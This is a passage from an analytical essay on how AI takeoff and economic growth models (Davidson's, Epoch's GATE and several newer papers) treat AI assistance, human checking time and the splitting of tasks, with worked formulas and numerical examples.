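Total spending on compute, like Davidson's revenue figures, covers both AI that replaces people and AI that helps them. Spending on a coding assistant raises the initial share just as spending on an unattended system would. This is an inference from the method, since Epoch doesn't discuss assistance here. If half the compute went to assistance, leaving it out would lower the initial share from 10% to about 5%, the bottom of Epoch's range.

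A mistake of this size would have little effect later in the simulation. Halfway up the curve, f would be 52.5% instead of 55%, and at full automation the difference disappears. So the calibration may include some credit for assistance in 2025, but that credit can't grow as assistants improve.

Assistance may also have influenced the point at which the curve starts to rise. Epoch chose the gap partly from studies that predict substantial automation or "exposure" to AI over the next decade, a period it equates with about five orders of magnitude more compute. One of these studies, by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half, which is an assistance multiplier of 2 or more. Epoch has therefore used evidence about when AI will speed up many tasks to help set when GATE's AI begins to take tasks over completely.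 If full automation comes later than such speed-ups, the curve should start to rise later, and rise more steeply if C₁ stays the same.

### Research and investment

In Davidson's and METR's models, the automated share enters the equation for AI research directly. In GATE it doesn't. The growth rate of software efficiency, S, depends on S itself and on the money spent on software research, I:

$$g_S = \theta\, S^{-0.32}\, I^{0.14}$$

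Another factor, left out here, slows growth as S approaches its limit. Automation helps research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to spend on research. Epoch chose total spending as the input partly for simplicity and partly because labor should matter less as AI takes over research.

Epoch derives the exponent of 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, for the effect of more research labor, by 0.35, for how much research labor extra money buys. If AI assistants let researchers do 1.5 times as much work for the same pay, an exponent of 0.4 would raise the growth of software efficiency from GATE's initial 70% a year to about 82%. In GATE, the extra work has no effect on growth because spending hasn't changed. Spending would have to rise about 3.2-fold to produce the same increase. The initial 70% reflects whatever help researchers already had when Epoch set the figure, so GATE misses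 only later improvements in that help.

Greenblatt raises a related concern in his review, where he says he couldn't tell how the model accounts for AI speeding up research as it becomes faster and more capable. He also thinks the model's assumptions effectively ignore superhuman speed and quality. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but the research equations support his first point. This omission probably matters more for takeoff forecasts than the missing term for assisted tasks in the wider economy, because AI laboratories are where assistance feeds back into better AI.

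Investment in GATE doesn't depend on the success of assistants either. Instead of Davidson's wake-up trigger, GATE has a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who allocates the whole world's resources and by default knows that full automation is coming. With the default parameters, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. *GATE* calls this unrealistic and attributes such results to the assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace people in every task. In an optional version, the planner is unsure how far automation can go and learns only from the share of tasks that are automated, so a coding assistant's revenue wouldn't affect its beliefs, even if that revenue reached billions of dollars.

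### What Epoch and its reviewers say about the limits

Epoch acknowledges that GATE uses a single constant, ρ, to represent all the ways people and AI complement each other, and that the real patterns are probably richer and change over time. Golub considers this a significant limitation. AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable might later manage or replace them, as in the work of Ide and Talamàs, and he suspects that many of GATE's qualitative results would be fragile if ρ could change. He doesn't recommend adding such changes to the current model, and notes that its production function already includes some complementarity between people and machines.

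Letting ρ change wouldn't introduce assisted work, though, because ρ affects only how the outputs of different tasks combine. Benzell separately objects that ρ has to be the same for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

GATE's list of tasks is fixed, as in Davidson's model. Epoch says the model leaves out new tasks and the possibility that economic incentives change the order of automation. In GATE, the number of tasks that need people can only fall, even if automation creates more checking work. Golub asks for more discussion of how ignoring new tasks affects the main predictions.

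Epoch also warns that important automation thresholds could come earlier or later than the model suggests, because effective compute combines advances that make AI cheaper at what it already does with advances that let it do something new. An assistant may need another kind of progress before it can work alone, such as making fewer mistakes that only an expert would notice. This kind of reliability may not improve at the same rate per unit of compute as everything else.

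In its technical account, Epoch says it could have modeled AI as gradually becoming a better substitute for people within each task, and expects that this "would produce similar predictions". This seems right for the end of the process, when AI can do everything under either approach, but more doubtful for the years before that. In the earlier example, where half of all tasks had a multiplier of 3, one approach gave 38% more output and the other gave no increase. Epoch doesn't report a simulation of the alternative.

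### Korinek and Suh's version

Epoch describes its automation curve as similar to the one Korinek and Suh (2024) use to study wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They also rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the complexity threshold for automation rises as technology improves. Capital or labor can do tasks below the threshold, and their contributions are added together. Only labor can do tasks above it. Neither this model nor GATE has a role for an AI assistant.

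In Korinek and Suh's scenarios that reach full automation, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of the complexity that machines can handle, as on the rising part of GATE's curve. Machines reach the most complex task after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another. The technology improves at a fixed rate, whereas in GATE its improvement depends on investment. Korinek and Suh's basic model also has no running cost that rises with task difficulty.

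The larger difference is that task complexity doesn't need an upper limit. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between its scenarios. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate but never reaches zero. If judging an AI's work is among the most complex tasks, people could go on doing it indefinitely. Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as judge and priest. Approving AI decisions would be another such job if the law required a person to do it.

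In their wage results, people crowd into fewer tasks as automation spreads, until it becomes worthwhile to move some of them back to automated tasks alongside the machines. Because labor and capital are perfect substitutes within a task, a worker then earns only what an equivalent unit of capital earns. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labor and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%. A model that wrongly counts assisted tasks as automated would predict this fall in wages too early, because the programmer whose feature can't ship without a review is not yet interchangeable with the AI.

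Korinek and Suh deal with this in a way GATE doesn't, by making the tasks much smaller. Their "atomistic" tasks are close to basic functions of the brain. Teaching economics, a single task in the US government's O*NET database of occupations, breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and many other tasks. They break prompt engineering down the same way, into deciding what output one wants, writing a prompt, entering it, reading the result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. On this view, building the programmer's feature consists of small tasks, each of which AI does either entirely or not at all.

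## Models in which a person checks the AI's work

If building a feature is a bundle of tiny tasks, as Korinek and Suh suggest, then one of those tasks is evaluating the AI's output, and the time it takes matters a great deal. Davidson's model and GATE have no variable for this time. Several economists and computer scientists have recently written models that do, or that at least divide a task between a person and an AI. These models can explain why an assistance multiplier might be 3 and not 30, and how it should change as AI makes fewer mistakes. None of them forecasts a takeoff, so they are mainly useful here as parts for a model that does.

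### Checking time and retries

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A step is *manual* if a person does it without AI. It is *augmented* if AI does it and a person writes the prompt and checks the result, which makes it an assisted task in the sense used here. It is *automated* if the AI's output goes straight into the next step without anyone looking at it.

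Suppose each attempt at an augmented step costs the worker t minutes, for prompting the AI and checking what comes back, and succeeds with probability q. After a failure the worker tries again. The average number of attempts is 1/q, so the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q}$$

If a step takes 10 minutes by hand and each check takes 3 minutes, the worker spends 3.3 minutes on the step at q = 0.9, so m is 3. If q is below 0.3, the worker is faster without the AI.

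A firm can also let AI do several steps in a row and have the worker check only the last output, an arrangement that Demirer, Horton and colleagues call a *chain*. Every step except the last is then automated. An attempt succeeds only if all its steps do, so with independent failures the expected time for a chain of n steps is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

Take three of the steps above, which together would take 30 minutes by hand:

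| Success rate per step (q) | Checking every step | Checking only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 minutes (m = 1.7) | 24 minutes (m = 1.25) |
| 0.9 | 10 minutes (m = 3) | 4.1 minutes (m = 7.3) |
| 0.99 | 9.1 minutes (m = 3.3) | 3.1 minutes (m = 9.7) |
| 1 | 9 minutes (m = 3.3) | 3 minutes (m = 10) |

At q = 0.5, one attempt in eight gets all three steps right, and the worker spends 3 minutes discovering each failure. At q = 0.9, nearly three attempts in four succeed, and each success needs one check instead of three.

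Neither formula includes the price of AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues assume that firms pay a flat subscription, so an extra run costs nothing. The worker still spends 4.1 minutes on the chain at q = 0.9, and would spend 3 minutes if the AI were flawless. So in this example, m can't exceed 3.3 if the worker checks every step, or 10 if the worker checks only the end, however cheap the AI becomes.

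Longer chains raise the ceiling. At q = 0.9 the best length is nine or ten steps, which gives an m of about 12. At q = 0.99 it is about a hundred steps, and m reaches about 122. These figures assume that checking the final output takes 3 minutes no matter how much work went into it, which seems fine for three steps but doubtful for a hundred. Demirer, Horton and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, and point out that chains still save time if each added step adds a little checking time. But this extra time lowers the ceiling a lot. If each added step lengthens the check by one minute, m stays below 10 for a chain of any length. Someone building a takeoff model would need to know how checking time grows with the amount of work checked, which may matter more than the success rate once AI is fairly reliable.

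### Why the order of steps matters

Chains can also lead a firm to give AI a step that it does badly. In one example from Demirer, Horton and colleagues, the first of three steps takes 25 units of time either to do by hand or to check, so using AI for that step alone saves nothing, though AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes 6 units by hand, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The third takes 8 units by hand or 4 to check, and AI gets it right 90% of the time. If the firm decides on each step separately, people do the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three and a person checks only the end, the total is 15.6, even though about three attempts in four fail. AI does the middle step because it lies between a slow step and one that is easy to check.

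In both GATE and Korinek and Suh's model, AI takes over tasks strictly in order, from the easiest for the machine to the hardest. In a model with chains of tasks, people can keep doing a task that is easy for AI because the tasks next to it are hard, while AI does a hard one.

AI progress can also have uneven effects. In a two-step example, AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and firms use no AI below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, they use it for the easier step. Above that, they chain both steps, and a further small improvement saves nearly thirty times as much time as it would have just below the threshold. Different workflows would presumably cross their thresholds at different times, so the economy as a whole would change more smoothly than any one firm.

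Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some evidence that chains exist, although most are short. They combined O\*NET, the government database of occupations, with data on what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it. Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than expected by chance. In a second dataset, where practitioners had written down the order, the average was 1.16. With runs this short, most AI use would belong in the "checking every step" column of the table. The usage data come from a study published in 2025, before agents could work alone for as long as they do now, so current chains are probably longer.

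Under further assumptions, the model of individual firms adds up to a production function for the whole economy:

$$Y^{\rho} = \theta_1 V^{\rho} + \theta_2 M^{\rho} + \theta_3 K^{\rho}$$

Here V is the labor of people who verify AI output, M is manual labor, K is capital, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Because ρ is negative, no amount of capital makes up for a shortage of people to verify the output. A takeoff model would need something close to this to include assisted work.

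But the weights depend on how firms organize their work around AI, so a forecaster would have to recalculate them as AI improved. The model also takes AI quality, q, as given and doesn't connect it to computing power or research, so the forecaster would have to supply a curve from effective compute to q.

### How much accuracy is worth buying

Li and colleagues provide something like that curve for one kind of AI. In their model a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be and pays for the accuracy. A task done without AI costs wτY, where w is the wage, τ is the human time per decision and Y is the number of decisions. With AI of accuracy a, the cost is

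$$\left[1-\delta\, r(a)\right] w\tau Y + \kappa(a,Y)$$

where δ is the share of the task that this kind of AI could do in principle and r is the share of that part which it actually takes over. The last term, κ, is the lowest cost of building and running an AI system that is accurate enough:

$$\kappa = c_F + c_D D + c_T M T + c_I I$$

The firm pays a fixed cost for engineers and also pays for D units of training data, training a model of size M for T steps, and running it for I hours. It keeps improving the model's accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labor it saves.

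To get from accuracy to labor, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes:

$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}}$$

with a maximum of 1. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the case, H_AI is what remains after the AI has, and H_req is what a typical employee would leave. If an X-ray shows one of two equally likely conditions, H_task is about 0.69. With an AI that leaves 0.2 and an employee who would leave 0.1, r is 0.83. The person does the other 17%, so if the task consists entirely of reading the X-ray, m is about 6. If reading it is only half the task, m is 1.7.

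Here, the person picks up exactly where the AI left off and spends no time checking its work for errors. Li and colleagues justify the link between uncertainty and time with psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when they had more possibilities to consider. Those experiments seem more relevant to sorting images than to reviewing someone else's code.

They fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings, with 50 runs each, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories from 2 to 500. They compared a small configuration with a medium one that has four times the data and a hundred times the training compute. From the small configuration to the medium one, the fitted r rises from 0.80 to 0.91 with two categories and from 0.35 to 0.75 with 500.

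The first change, though it looks minor, cuts the human time left on the visual part by more than half, from 20% to 9%, and raises m from about 5 to about 11. With 500 categories, m rises from 1.5 to 4. A takeoff model needs this kind of relationship between compute and remaining human time. But the largest model in these experiments had 88 million parameters, and Li and colleagues warn against extrapolating far outside the range they tested.

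They used the fitted costs and a survey of 3,778 people to estimate how much of the US work exposed to computer vision is worth automating. If every firm has to build its own system, 10.8% of that work, measured by pay, is worth automating, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one system can serve the entire economy, the share rises to 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation.

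Partial automation results mostly when firms build AI for themselves, though some tasks may be only partly automated even when a whole industry shares a system. With a shared system, nearly all the savings on airport security screeners come from full automation, but the work of zoologists, who have to tell apart some 260 kinds of animal, is only partly automated.

This model holds wages, the price of computing and the list of tasks fixed. In a takeoff, computing would become cheaper as AI improved, which would presumably move more tasks to r = 1.

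### When workers choose how carefully to check

The first two models assume that the finished work is good enough. In the first, the worker always recognizes a failed attempt, and in the second, the person always brings the task up to the required accuracy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption and lets workers decide how much effort to put into checking.

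A worker hands a task to AI with probability d and checks the result with effort s. The worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. If the AI makes a mistake, the worker notices it with probability φ(s) and redoes the task by hand. The overall chance of success is

$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\left[p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w\right]$$

and the expected cost is

$$(1-d)\,C_w + d\left[C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\right]$$

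where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. Both expressions are straight lines in d, so the worker's best choice is to delegate either always or never. This leaves three ways of working: by hand, by AI with checks, and by AI without checks. A small change in how well someone can spot errors, or in how good the AI is, can move them abruptly from one to another.

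The worker's choice may be bad for the employer. In the main example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. By delegating without checking, the worker loses 10% of 14, or 1.4 units, so someone who is poor at checking will do it whenever the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort by hand. The employer loses 2.6 units and saves at most 1.5, because only 30% of the worker's effort counts against its payoff, so it never wants the unchecked delegation that the worker often prefers.

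Better AI can lower a worker's success rate. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, workers delegate any task that would take them more than 0.7 units of effort, a lower threshold than before. A worker who is bad at checking and who needs 1 unit of effort for the task used to do it by hand, with a 75% success rate. Now they delegate it, and the success rate falls to 70%. Huang and colleagues also find that workers who overestimate the AI are more likely to delegate too much, and that rewarding visible checking helps.

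Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician alone agreed with expert radiologists on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The AI cut the time per case by about a third, so m was about 1.5, but the speedup per fully correct diagnosis was only about 1.3. Fitting the model to these numbers implies that the clinician spent most of the time checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI is weak evidence, and they offer the exercise as a way to estimate parameters, not as a test of the model.

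This model suggests that forecasters shouldn't simply multiply research labor by m, because faster work may contain more errors. It also suggests that the absence of a human check doesn't prove that AI can do the task. For example, if engineers at a laboratory stop reading AI-written code because reading it is tedious, a survey of their working hours would show more automation than the AI's abilities justify. The model covers one worker and one task at a time, and p_a doesn't depend on compute, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how fast AI improves.

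### Verification as a limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying is

$$c_H = \frac{w\, t_{fb}}{S}$$

where w is the verifier's wage, t_fb is how long a mistake takes to show up and S is the verifier's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. If a firm can afford to verify work whose flaws appear within a month, verifiers with twice the experience would let it go up to two months, provided their wages didn't rise too.

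The verifiable share, s_v, is the fraction of tasks that are both cheap enough to automate and cheap enough to verify. Only that share of AI labor counts as productive:

$$L_m = T_m + s_v L_a, \qquad L_E = L_{nm}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_m^{\,\alpha}$$

Here T_m is human time spent on measurable work, L_a is AI labor, and L_nm is human work that nobody can yet reduce to a metric, including steering and verifying AI. L_E, the effective labor in the economy, combines the two kinds of work. To the extent that the rest of the AI labor departs from what people intended, it uses up resources without producing anything of value, which has much the same effect in the equations as faster depreciation of the capital stock.

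In Catalini and colleagues' production function, verification slows growth without capping it. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that economic value "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". If α is 0.5, people contribute little to measurable work, and s_v stays at 40%, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises effective labor tenfold, and another hundredfold increase raises it tenfold again. There is no cap partly because the function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is higher than the values that Davidson and Epoch use.

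The other reason is that s_v depends on the cost of verifying a task, not on how much output there is to verify. Catalini and colleagues do note in their text that judging the work of a hundred agents at once is a matter of throughput. If every piece of output needed its own check, there would be a strict cap on verified output. A thousand people working 40 hours a week, at 3 minutes per check, can check 800,000 pieces of work a week, no matter how many the AI produces.

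In the paper, unlike in the other models and the takeoff models, the supply of good checkers can shrink. People learn to check work by doing it themselves. If AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, there will be fewer experienced checkers later, when there is more work to check. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the human research workforce only grows. Whether such a shortage matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. Training an expert takes years, so a takeoff of two or three years would mostly rely on people who are already experts.

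This model includes computing power, through the cost of automation, so it is closer to the takeoff models than the other accounts of checking are. But its core version takes the path of computing power as given, and AI doesn't speed up the research that would make more of it available. The model can therefore describe what happens as computing power grows, but it can't predict when.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

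Human time would go much further if people dealt only with the problems that AI couldn't solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study organizations that work this way, with less knowledgeable people doing routine work and more knowledgeable "solvers" handling the exceptions. In a law firm, for example, associates take difficult questions to a partner, so the partner's time limits the firm. AI, by contrast, is a form of knowledge that firms can scale up and that time doesn't constrain, according to Princeton University's (2025) summary of a talk by Talamàs.

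Ide and Talamàs distinguish two kinds of AI. *Autonomous* AI can do routine work as a co-worker and help others with exceptions. *Non-autonomous* AI can only help, as a copilot. In the law firm, a non-autonomous AI would answer some of the associates' questions, while an autonomous one could take on its own cases and bring the hard ones to the partner.

Non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, who get expert help that used to be scarce, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule requiring a person on every task would help less knowledgeable workers but reduce output.

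Handling only the exceptions takes less human time than checking everything. In the earlier example of a 10-minute step with a success rate of 0.9, the expected time is 3.3 minutes if a person checks every attempt. If the AI instead passes on the 10% of cases it can't solve and a person does those by hand, the average falls to 1 minute, and m rises from 3 to 10. This works only if the AI can detect its own failures. If it is confidently wrong in those 10% of cases, it passes none of them on, and its mistakes go uncorrected.

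Ide and Talamàs's framework is useful for takeoff models because it treats an AI's autonomy separately from its knowledge. Two AIs could know equally much, but regulation or unreliability could limit one of them to giving advice. In Davidson's model and in GATE, by contrast, more effective compute directly raises the share of tasks that are automated. A forecaster could use the framework to let knowledge follow effective compute while autonomy rose separately and more slowly. However, the framework doesn't explain how an AI goes from advising to working alone, which is the change that most affects a forecast.

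### Letting AI do the checking

The time people spend checking would matter less if AI could check its own work. An AI that can write code can also run tests, look for mistakes and reject bad attempts before a person sees them. AI checking gets cheaper as computing does, so human checking time might be a temporary limit.

With three steps at q = 0.5, checking only the end took 24 minutes. Suppose a second AI reviews each attempt first, never rejects good work, and catches 90% of the bad attempts. Most of what reaches the person is then good, and the formula for chains gives an expected human time of about 5 minutes. That raises m from 1.25 to almost 6 with no improvement in the first AI. As the reviewer gets better, the time approaches 3 minutes, the minimum while a person still makes the final check.

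Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checking will become very cheap, and expect firms to use it. They worry that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, especially if the two have the same architecture, and so will accept the same plausible mistakes. If shared blind spots mean that the reviewer in the example catches only half of the bad attempts, the expected human time rises from 5 minutes to 13.5. Catalini and colleagues assume that the two AIs' blind spots are strongly correlated, but don't measure this. A reviewer trained differently, or one that can run the code, might share far fewer blind spots with the AI that wrote it.

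They also define the problem so that human verification is hard to eliminate. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test (a small automatic test of one part of a program), they reclassify it as execution, which leaves people only the checks that nobody has managed to measure. People are therefore the bottleneck in verification almost by definition, but how quickly the remaining human part shrinks is an open question.

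The model by Li and colleagues, by contrast, has no final human check. AI takes over fully once it is as accurate as a typical employee. This standard is reasonable for many jobs, since firms already send out plenty of human work that no one has reviewed. It is less convincing where a single error could do serious damage, or where somebody has to take responsibility for the result.

In the example, with q = 0.9 per step and a reviewer that catches 90% of bad attempts, about 3.6% of the work that passes is still wrong. A firm might accept that error rate for internal reports but not for changes to a billion-dollar training run. Where the firm accepts it, the last 3 minutes of human time disappear all at once, much as they do at GATE's threshold. The date, however, depends on how much error the firm will tolerate as well as on the size of the largest training run.

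## Whether assistance can be counted as automation of smaller tasks

A defender of Davidson's model or of GATE could reply that neither needs a variable for checking, because both already include assistance as long as their tasks are small enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any assisted task splits into smaller tasks. Building a feature splits into describing it, writing the code and reviewing the code.
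2. AI does some of these smaller tasks with no human labor, and people do the others without AI.
3. So a model that counts the AI's tasks as automated and the people's tasks as manual includes everything that assistance contributes.

The argument has some support in the literature. Davidson asks readers to think of tasks as the lowest-level subtasks, and Korinek and Suh divide work almost down to the level of brain functions. Jones and Tonetti also count small tasks. To measure automation, they had OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. A partly automated task could get a score such as 35%. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

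However, a score of 35% is ambiguous because, under the published instructions, the tool must also account for how many producers have automated the task. The score could mean that machines do 35% of the work at every firm, as the splitting argument requires, or that they do all of it at 35% of firms.

### An example in which splitting works

Suppose AI has automated 20% of tasks and helps people with another 40%, on which m is 2. People do the remaining 40% by hand. Suppose also that AI only keeps pace with people on the automated tasks, so the output of every task rises by the same factor. A unit of output that used to take 1 unit of human time now takes 0.4 for the manual tasks and 0.4/2 for the assisted ones, so output rises by a factor of

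$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.4/2} = 1.67$$

A modeler who ignored the assistance would get 1/0.8, or 1.25. One who called the assisted tasks automated would get 1/0.4, or 2.5.

Under the splitting argument, each assisted task is split in half, and the AI does one half. The automated share f is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the speed-up is 1/(1 − 0.4), which is also 1.67. So splitting is a good way to count assistance under a simple rule like METR's, provided the modeler divides the tasks in the right place.

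### Finding the right place to split

The halves in the example came from knowing m. With a fixed list of tasks, the modeler instead knows how long people spent on each part before they had AI. Those times give the right split only if the person's part takes as long with AI as it did without.

The programmer whose six-hour feature now takes two hours may have previously spent half an hour deciding what the feature should do, four hours writing the code, and an hour and a half testing it and fixing mistakes. If AI takes over the four hours of writing code, two-thirds of the task is automated, and the implied speed-up of 3 is correct.

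But people who have just written code already know what it does, so the programmer might have spent five and a half hours writing the feature by hand, making decisions along the way, and only half an hour checking it. The split would then put 92% of the task in the automated share and imply a speed-up of 12. The real speed-up is still 3, because working with the AI adds an hour and a half of explaining the feature to it and getting to know unfamiliar code.

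Reviewing code isn't a new task, since senior programmers have always read their colleagues' work, but a task list from 2020 would give too little weight to both reviewing and prompting. Adding "checking AI output" as a separate task has its own problem because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, a longer list of tasks can easily mean less output when every task is essential.

Their solution is to keep the list fixed and add new *procedures* for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Similarly, having AI write code that a person reviews could be a new procedure for the old task of writing software. This avoids the problem of new tasks, but it no longer splits the work into smaller tasks, because the whole procedure, including the review, belongs to one task. It also fits awkwardly with their equations,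 in which each procedure uses either capital or labor, because a tractor with a farmer in the cab uses both.

### More drafts, more checks

The example also assumed one check per finished piece of work, but people have to check failed drafts too, and AI makes extra drafts easy to produce. If the company generates five versions of each feature and has the programmer pick the best, the programmer reads all five. The human part of the task has then grown even though the AI writes code as well as before, so a split based on last year's working habits would be out of date.

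A modeler might instead split the work by case, and count 90% of feature-building as automated if AI gets 90 features out of 100 right. This would be correct if somebody knew in advance which 90 would succeed, but usually people have to check all 100 to find out. In the earlier example of a 10-minute step with a 3-minute check, a 90% success rate gave an m of 3, while counting 90% of the steps as automated would imply a speed-up of 10.

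### Parts that don't come apart

A task may be impractical to split even if it can be divided on paper. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, firms decide how to bundle steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, weighing the gains from specialization against the cost of coordination. Handing over half-finished work takes time that isn't part of either smaller task. The best way to divide up the work also changes as AI improves, which a fixed list of tasks can't reflect.

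Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy quotes a 2018 finding by Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, that few occupations are fully automatable, and that realizing machine learning's potential "usually requires redesign of job task content". Davidson uses this finding to argue for a smaller effective compute gap. The finding is also a reason to doubt that a company can give AI its part of a job and leave everything else unchanged.

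In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, and observes that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating even 75% of the tasks in a job can raise the wages of the people who do the rest. A radiologist's job is easy to split into tasks such as talking to patients and reading scans, but the reading itself is harder to split. If a radiologist still has to look at every image that the AI has read, it is hard to name a part of the reading that the AI does entirely.

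### Why unlimited AI labor makes splitting fail

Even when a task is split in the right place, counting assistance as automation of the smaller tasks gives wrong results if AI far outpaces people.

Keep the same economy, with 20% of tasks automated, 40% assisted with m = 2 and 40% manual. Now let there be unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, let people move to wherever they add most, and set σ to 2/3, Davidson's best guess. If each manual task gets ℓ units of labor and each assisted task gets ℓ_a, output is

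$$Y = \left[0.4\,(2\ell_a)^{-1/2} + 0.4\,\ell^{-1/2}\right]^{-2}$$

The automated tasks have dropped out, as they did in the derivation of Davidson's maximum.

People move until an extra hour adds as much to output on an assisted task as on a manual one. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

$$\ell_a = 2^{-1/3}\,\ell \approx 0.79\,\ell$$

so each assisted task gets about a fifth less labor than each manual task. With a workforce of 1, the labor on all these tasks has to satisfy 0.4ℓ_a + 0.4ℓ = 1. Solving for ℓ and substituting into the first equation gives

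$$Y = \left(0.4\times 2^{-1/3} + 0.4\right)^{-3} = 2.71$$

This is a special case of Jones and Tonetti's general formula in which each person produces twice as much on the assisted tasks. The table compares this result with those from the other counting rules. The middle column uses a σ of 0.3, the value in the March 2026 version of their paper (another draft used 0.5).

| Counting rule | AI keeps pace | Unlimited AI labor, σ = 0.3 | Unlimited AI labor, σ = 2/3 |
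|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore assistance | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| Count assisted tasks with m = 2 | 1.67 | 1.87 | 2.71 |
| Split assisted tasks in half | 1.67 | 2.07 | 4.63 |
| Call assisted tasks automated | 2.5 | 3.70 | 15.6 |

With σ = 2/3, the split that was exactly right before now overstates output by about 70%. This is because splitting makes drafting and checking separate tasks, and in the model, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Suppose 10 drafts and 10 checks used to produce 10 features. With unlimited drafts and the same 10 checks, the formula gives 40 features, even though 30 of them are unchecked.

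There is a further gain because people no longer write drafts. They can put all their time into checking, so the 10 checks become 20 and the 40 features become 80. The split has in effect replaced an m of 2 with an m of 8. In general, it replaces m with

$$m^{\,1/(1-\sigma)}$$

This is why the error is much smaller at σ = 0.3, where an m of 2 becomes about 2.7, and zero at σ = 0.

A modeler can fix the split by using two values of σ, one for how drafts and checks combine within a task and another for how tasks combine in the economy. If every feature needs one draft and one check, the inner σ is zero and the answer is again 2.71. An inner σ of zero may be too strict, since a company with plenty of drafts can run automatic tests on them and send only the best to a person. The study of GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated 0.25 for a similar quantity, which would raise the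 answer to about 3.0, still much closer to 2.71 than to 4.63.

So the splitting argument works only in a model with an extra layer that neither Davidson's model nor GATE has. The modeler would also need to know how much human time each draft requires, which is most of the information needed to estimate m, so it seems simpler to put m in the model directly.

### Help on the weakest links

Splitting also directs attention to the AI's part of the work, when in a model with a low σ the human part usually matters more. Jones and Tonetti break productivity growth down as

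$$\text{productivity growth} = s_K\,\hat\psi_k + s_L\,\hat\psi_\ell + \hat Z$$

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, ψ̂_k and ψ̂_ℓ are the rates at which machines and people get better at the tasks they do, and Ẑ is everything else. Capital earned 42% of income in US private business in 2023, so a 1% improvement in machines was worth 0.42%, and a 1% improvement in people's work on their own tasks was worth 0.58%.

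The difference is clearer in the worked example with σ = 2/3. AI labor on the automated tasks is already unlimited, so adding more would not change output, but raising m from 2 to 3 on the assisted tasks would increase output from 2.71 to 3.22.

Even modest assistance can capture much of the gain from automation. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at half of the work that people now do, which accounts for about a third of GDP. If σ = 0.3 and nobody changes tasks, GDP would rise by a little under 20%. By the same formula, doubling output on those tasks would raise GDP by about 14%, a figure that isn't in their paper. Full automation would raise GDP further if the people it replaced moved to other work, which this comparison leaves out.

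The historical evidence seems to point the other way. From 1950 to 2023, productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that improvements in people and all other sources together contributed at most −0.1% a year. If businesses had automated none of the tasks that people still did in 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

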